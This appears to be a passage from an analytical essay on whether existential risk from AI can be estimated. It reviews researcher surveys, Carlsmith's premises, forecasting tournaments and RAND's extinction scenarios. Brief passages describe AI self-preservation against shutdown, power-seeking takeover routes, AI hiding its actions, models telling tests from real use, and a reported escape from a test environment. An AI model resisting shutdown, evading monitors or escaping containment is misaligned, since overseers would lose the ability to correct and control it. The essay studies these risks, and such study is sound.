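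One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people were given this wording, and that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

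The other respondents got one of two variants. The median stayed at 5% when the question added a limit of 100 years, but rose to 10% when it specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI. That is odd, because loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so it can't be likelier than all the ways together. Grace's team assigned the wordings at random, so differences of opinion between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same effect in the 1980s, when people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as likelier than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

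A different question format can change the answers far more. Grace mentions a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than under the usual wording. Grace replies that researchers have observed this only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but it doesn't explain why the format mattered so much.

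It is also unclear which outcomes the respondents had in mind. The question covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment, though headlines in January 2024 reported the result as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes and AI researchers seem generally more concerned about those. She included disempowerment to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. Her question is therefore closer to the philosophers' broad definitions of existential risk than to the extinction-only definition in American law.

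### Who answered, and who didn't

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many had an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation, as she usually does with requests from strangers, and pointed out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. According to the article, AI Impacts has also received money from effective altruist organisations that campaign about existential risk.

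Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. He has a point, but more detail might not have produced lower estimates, since the version of the question that named a cause got the highest median.

Grace's best evidence against a biased sample comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They also gave a median of 5%, so the headline figure can't be the result of especially worried researchers responding in large numbers.

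This defence also makes the 5% figure harder to interpret. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, respondents who say 5% may often mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Such answers still contradict the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, but they may not be real estimates of its probability.

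### Asking for a worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team based at University College London asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words instead of estimating probabilities. The survey ran in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 randomly selected people who had written recent AI papers on a large preprint site, and offered no payment. They analysed 4,260 questionnaires, 3,718 of which included an answer to this question.

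The team sorted the answers by hand after software gave unhelpful results. One researcher drew up categories from a tenth of the answers. The team then refined these to 51 categories and assigned up to three to each answer. The table shows the four most common categories and five with some connection to existential risk.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
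| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, behind hype and bias. But an answer from someone who fears that people will permanently lose control of AI could fall into any of the last five rows. Those rows add up to 12%, more than malicious use, although this total may count some answers twice. Worries about how people use AI are also split across categories. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which is about twice the share for AI itself getting out of control, even when all five rows are counted.

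O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, but their other results make this less clear. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Many researchers apparently expect very powerful AI but worry more about fraud and fake news.

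The 3.4% counts answers that the team put under the heading "existential risk", not people who used the term. The team's example, "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", doesn't contain it. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Karanam also thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a niche ideology in Silicon Valley into the mainstream. That may be true, but showing it would require counting the researchers' own words.

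### Each team's criticism of the other

The UCL team say that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that requiring answers as probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The last complaint is partly unfair because, as Grace explains, half of the respondents were asked about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

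Grace criticises the UCL survey's response rate, which she gives as 4%, compared with 15% for her own. The UCL paper reports 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct, because 7.6% of the people invited started the questionnaire and about 4% were included in the analysis. Grace's 15% counts everyone who answered any question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison, and her rate is about twice as high, not four times. She also notes that the UCL team excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires and reported no efforts to reduce or measure bias from people who didn't reply. The team say they kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked the consent box.

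Neither team is neutral. AI Impacts has long been interested in existential risk, and the UCL researchers present their result as a "corrective" to a field they think concentrates on speculative dangers. AI Impacts seems to have the better sample. UCL's question is better for learning what researchers think about day to day, but it can't show whether they consider extinction possible.

### One group, two headlines

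Both results can be true of the same people. In a hypothetical example, 100 researchers each give a probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and then each name one worry.

| Researchers | Probability | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | Misinformation, hype, bias |
| 24 | 5% | Malicious use, jobs |
| 24 | 20% | Misuse, concentration of power |
| 12 | 85% | 3 name extinction, 4 name alignment or control, 5 name something related |

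If the researchers line up from the lowest probability to the highest, the two in the middle both say 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is

(40 × 0 + 24 × 5 + 24 × 20 + 12 × 85) ÷ 100 = 16.2%

From the AI Impacts figures, a reporter could accurately write either that most AI researchers (60 of the 100) see at least a 5% chance of disaster or that only 3% are most worried about extinction.

The 48 people in the middle rows are consistent in their answers. Most homeowners would admit that their house could burn down, and many insure against it, but when asked what worries them about the house, they will probably mention the damp. People tend to name the trouble they expect rather than the worst they can imagine. The table shows that neither survey refutes the other, but it doesn't prove that real researchers are distributed this way.

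In the UCL survey, about 87% of the researchers also thought that AI's benefits outweigh or at least balance its risks. That is harder to reconcile with a 5% risk of disaster. Someone could accept a one-in-twenty chance of extinction in return for cures for most diseases, but that would be an unusual trade to accept. It seems more likely that many people who answer 5% haven't considered what it implies.

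### Which safety concepts researchers know

Researchers could also dismiss a danger because they have never heard the arguments for it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning on how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. About 10% of those contacted took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

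One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, because these help with almost any final goal. Stuart Russell often uses the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Much of the argument that advanced AI would seek power depends on this idea.

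In Field's survey, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. By comparison, a third knew nothing or almost nothing about the alignment problem. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

Some experts accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. While 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, a smaller share knew even a little about instrumental convergence. The survey also found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the detailed results say 77%), and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. These two shares add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth or so of the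 experts must have agreed with both statements, which is a reasonable position.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, in some cases from Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, and their opinions hardly changed. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the passages would probably have had more effect, although reading a few paragraphs is not the same as knowing the research.

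### Newer surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risk, in which the experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

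These numbers look much more alarming than the AI Impacts median, but "catastrophic" covered far smaller harms. It included anything that caused more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause that much damage in a year. They mention that forecasting tournaments which set the threshold at around 800 million deaths got answers of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. The tournaments had different participants, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but it must explain much of it.

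The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more concerned than other experts. But when all the panellists chose their three main concerns, only 21.6% included dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe. Only panellists with relevant expertise had estimated that chance, so the comparison is imperfect, but like the invented group of 100, it suggests that people can think a disaster is quite likely without putting it at the top of their list.

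Groups that select themselves for an interest in existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people who were going to a summit for leaders in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. A month later, Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked almost the same question as AI Impacts, but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Before Soares started speaking, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. Neither figure is good evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

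Nearly all these answers came before the main events of 2026. Grace's are from 2023, UCL's from 2024 and the Delphi panel's from late 2025. The summit and the Harvard talk also took place before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and researchers issued their warnings in September. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, credits such incidents and warnings with making self-improving AI central to public debate. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

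A more recent survey suggests that concern has spread. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher might support such a policy because of cyberattacks or unemployment and still think extinction absurd, so the result can't be compared directly with a median of 5%.

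### Recognition, use and meaning

AI researchers clearly understand the *idea* of existential risk. At least 95% of the people who took the AI Impacts survey answered a question about extinction or similar disempowerment, and few seem to have found it meaningless. But the question described the outcome without using the term. Field asked about "catastrophic risks", and none of the risks in the Delphi study has "existential" in its name. None of these surveys asked researchers what they think "existential risk" means.

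Few researchers seem to use the term unprompted, judging by the UCL answers and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. It warns that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it, but does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". The organisers may have avoided those words to attract more signatures, so their absence is weak evidence of how the signatories talk among themselves.

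A term can be technical even if few people in the field use it. In Field's survey, 41% of the experts knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard kind of statistical model. Machine learning is a large field, and people learn the vocabulary of their own specialty. People who work on AI safety are similarly the main users of "existential risk".

Even people who know the subject well disagree about what the term means. One person in the summit survey put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. In Field's survey, one expert complained that people picture a rogue AI when the real danger is damage to society that accumulates slowly, which is close to what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative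 risk.

The term therefore only partly meets the test of being used by specialists. AI researchers understand the idea, and many give it a probability well above zero. Safety specialists use the term, but most other AI researchers apparently don't need it. A survey that collects a single number from each respondent also can't show whether two people who both answer 5% have the same outcome in mind.

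## Whether the risk can be estimated

Risk is usually calculated as probability times loss. This is hard to do for existential risk from AI because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, researchers have no agreed model for calculating the probability, and some people treat the loss as unlimited. An insurer who puts a driver's chance of an accident at 2% can explain where the figure came from and check it against next year's claims, but the AI researchers who gave a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment in a survey could not do the same for theirs. Critics conclude that any number for existential risk from AI may carry no information.

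### The case against the numbers

The best-known version of this objection comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One way is to count similar events, as insurers count accidents among similar drivers. People have tried this for AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

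Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often very large asteroids hit the Earth without having seen one hit. Nobody has a comparable rule for technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

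A forecaster can wildly exaggerate tiny risks and still have an excellent record, so a good record may be weak grounds for trusting someone's estimates of such risks. In a hypothetical case, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

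This argument is strongest for very small probabilities. By the same rough formula and the more sensitive scoring rule, a forecaster who never went below 20% would stand out after hundreds of forecasts. But those forecasts would be about elections and wars, and skill at predicting them may not carry over to superintelligence.

The unlimited loss causes a different problem, because if extinction is infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, whether the chance is one in two or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is a reason to believe in God. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid the problem by applying the formula only where the expected loss is finite. The problem affects anyone who wants to rank every policy with a single calculation, but people can still ask how likely extinction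 is without deciding how bad it would be.

The broader claim by Bareis and colleagues, that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, isn't quite right. If someone predicts that AI will kill everyone by 2070 and people are still alive in 2071, the prediction was false. The claim is right about probabilities, though. A 5% chance of extinction is compatible with survival, just as a 30% chance of rain is compatible with a dry day. Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so people can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance, but nobody can do that with human extinction, which can happen only once.

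Bareis and colleagues also think that using numbers makes writers look like experts and discourages readers from asking about the reasoning. The papers in their review give some grounds for this suspicion. In one, Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In another, according to the review, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini speculate that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%.

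Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these estimates in public policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom must give reasons that a reasonable person could accept. They also say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, a surprisingly confident claim in an essay about how little anyone knows. It is possible to know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is (a smoke alarm makes a house safer whatever the chance of a fire), but supporters of restrictions can make the same argument. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer essay from 2025, recommends policies that make society more resilient whichever forecast turns out to be right.

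### "p(doom)"

The informal name for a person's own estimate of the risk is p(doom), from the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. Kevin Roose of the New York Times traced the term to LessWrong in December 2023. His best guess was that a programmer called Tim Tyler coined it there in 2009, and Tyler told him it was meant to be vague about both the date and the kind of doom. It was an in-joke for years, until the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 led interviewers to ask people for their figures.

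Published estimates are still vague about what they measure. Grey and Segerie list figures that range from 0% for Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and point out that many of the people listed give no time limit and don't mean the same thing by "doom". They list Paul Christiano at 46%, but a journalist could also fairly quote 22% as his p(doom). In the 2023 post that the 46% comes from, he gave that probability for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and 22% for an AI takeover.

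Listeners interpret the numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought 15% was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. A p(doom) is useful in conversation, but only as a rough indication of how worried someone is.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A more careful method is to divide the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. The standard example is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written when he worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how power would help them. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

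0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The last two columns of the table show how the result changes if one probability moves by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
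| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
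| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

No single change matters much, but small changes in the same direction compound. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten points gives a result of 12%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. A pessimist and an optimist could therefore differ by a factor of more than six without disagreeing much about any premise. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022, his estimate was above 10%.

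The number of premises can also bias the estimate. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so every extra premise tends to lower the product. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, while ten give 11%. Carlsmith checked this with a three-premise version and got about 5% again, but he deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so this wasn't an independent test. The product can also be too low because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone built it out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regarded his product as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe.

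Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that estimates like this should allow for great uncertainty about each step. His best estimate is about 1.6%, and he thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if the risk is probably below 3%, the figure to use in decisions could be much higher. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 41%. Someone deciding what to do should then treat the risk as 9%, the average of the two weighted by their chances.

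Carlsmith's argument is still useful even if multiplying his probabilities doesn't give a useful estimate. Two people who both say 5% can find out whether they agree about the premises, and can revise one step when they learn something. Someone who thinks that the systems in the first premise already exist can set it to 100%, which raises the result to 7.9%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims and examines the evidence for each. Researchers can test one of these claims, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

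### The forecasting tournament

Forecasting tournaments rely on people with good records instead of a chain of premises. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known one on existential risk over several months in 2022. It included 80 experts, some of them on AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well at predicting world events. Participants explained their forecasts, argued in teams and could earn money for persuading others. Because the organisers couldn't score forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, they also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

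Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind, give these figures for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed" by months of discussion, which suggests that the groups didn't disagree only because they knew different facts. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, because people trained in forecasting have done better than subject experts in other fields. But they still have little trust in the superforecasters, because the written explanations contained the same kind of speculation about superintelligence that anyone might offer.

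The institute then asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't to spend eight weeks examining their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group ended with a median estimate of about 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with about 0.1%. But over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at around 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how fast the world changes, and people's views on that depend as much on their general outlook as on anything about AI.

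Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters also underestimated progress in an earlier contest, which Grey and Segerie describe. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and it scored 50.3%.

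These misses weaken the case for trusting the superforecasters' low figure, but they don't show that the higher one is right. People can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be correct that it won't kill everyone. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

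In 2025 a RAND team tried a method that avoids probabilities. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, asked whether AI *could* kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then looked for scenarios that would prove it wrong. (The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls this a set of wargames and simulations, but Vermeer describes an analysis on paper.)

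They considered three routes:

- Nuclear war probably wouldn't be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- Engineered diseases could plausibly do it, though with difficulty. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would therefore also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
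- Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough, since people could move towards the poles. Far more powerful greenhouse gases, made secretly on an industrial scale, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to get people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. They judged extinction extremely difficult to cause but not impossible, and thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, even by accident.

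Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the RAND team overstated how hard it would be for an AI to cause human extinction. An AI that had already taken control of society could order people to do much of the work and take as long as it needed. The criticism is fair, but it moves the difficulty to an earlier step, because the AI would first have to take control.

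The first of the four requirements is also debatable, because in the scenario ÓhÉigeartaigh considers most direct, extinction is a side effect and the system does not need to have it as a goal. Vermeer's team looked only at extinction, so their result has little bearing on permanent disempowerment.

The study cannot establish how likely any of this is, but it does show that researchers can do ordinary technical work on the subject, since others can check claims about warheads, lethality and the atmosphere. The team were sceptical and tried to rule out extinction, but they were unable to do so.

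### Agreement among language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives a good reason not to take close agreement between estimates as a sign of accuracy. In November he gave 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, word for word. He asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings.

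The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the human researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%. Newer models' answers were closer together than those of older models. Reasoning for longer made almost no difference to the models' best estimates, so they don't seem to have worked out the 10% while answering.

Kauk warns that the answers "are not independent judgments", so they can't be counted as 241 separate votes. The models learned from text that probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether more capable systems might know something about themselves, but says his data don't show it.

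Narayanan and Kapoor worry that later forecasters will start from the tournament's published medians and adjust them slightly, which would make estimates converge without any new evidence.

### The comparison with nuclear war

Defenders of the estimates reply that other accepted risks also lack frequency data. The uncertain probability of nuclear war, for example, does not usually lead people to call it an unscientific category. RAND (2024), in its assessment for the US government, covered both nuclear war and AI and promised estimates of likelihood only "where feasible".

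The historical record is not much help in estimating the risk of nuclear war. No nuclear war has occurred since 1945. If the annual risk were 5%, the chance of going 81 years without one would be under 2%, so the true risk has probably been lower than that. But the chance would be 44% at an annual risk of 1%, and 92% at 0.1%. We can't tell from the record whether 1% or 0.1% is closer to the truth, and the difference matters a great deal for policy.

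Analysts therefore divide nuclear war into steps, much as Carlsmith did with AI. In 2008 Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who later signed the statement on extinction, estimated the risk that a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis would end in full-scale nuclear war. He put it at between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range.

So if the lack of frequency data disqualifies existential risk from AI, it also disqualifies nuclear war. The AI estimates still rest on weaker evidence than the nuclear ones. Governments have tested about two thousand nuclear weapons, and historians have documented crises and false alarms in which war came close. Hellman could start from those crises, while Carlsmith had to estimate how systems that nobody had yet built would behave.

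A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another difficulty. Astronomers can work out how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody tried to stop them. AI has no such baseline, because the companies that make it more powerful also try to make it follow instructions, if only because that helps them sell it. An estimate of the risk is therefore partly a forecast of how hard they and everyone else will work to control AI, and a frightening estimate may make them work harder.

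### Measuring the earlier steps

The other reply is that researchers can study what would have to happen before a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest replacing the question of how likely AI is to cause extinction with narrower ones:

- If a system does something dangerous, how often do people notice in time?
- If they notice in time, how often do they manage to stop it?
- If they fail to stop it, how often can society keep essential services running or restore them?

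Researchers can measure all of these for a particular system and kind of failure. For example, a company can plant dangerous behaviour in a test and count how often its monitors catch it. Carlsmith's fourth premise, which involves a trillion dollars of damage, is also observable. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people would notice damage on that scale, possibly in time to act.

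This reply works for the early steps but is weaker for the later ones. Catching a planted fault in today's systems doesn't show that anyone would catch a much cleverer system that was hiding something. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that recovery from a local failure doesn't measure recovery from a worldwide one, and that a final estimate would still need assumptions about things nobody has seen. Even the early steps are getting harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. This is evidence for one of the claims behind Carlsmith's argument, but also makes evidence about the others less reliable.

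The fifth test is whether a risk can be estimated or tied to things that people can observe. An outsider can't check any probability given for existential risk from AI, so a figure such as 5% or 10% should be treated as a summary of someone's judgement. But the risk has identifiable steps, and researchers can already measure some of them. It therefore partly passes the test, though it would fail if tests of AI systems stopped being informative.
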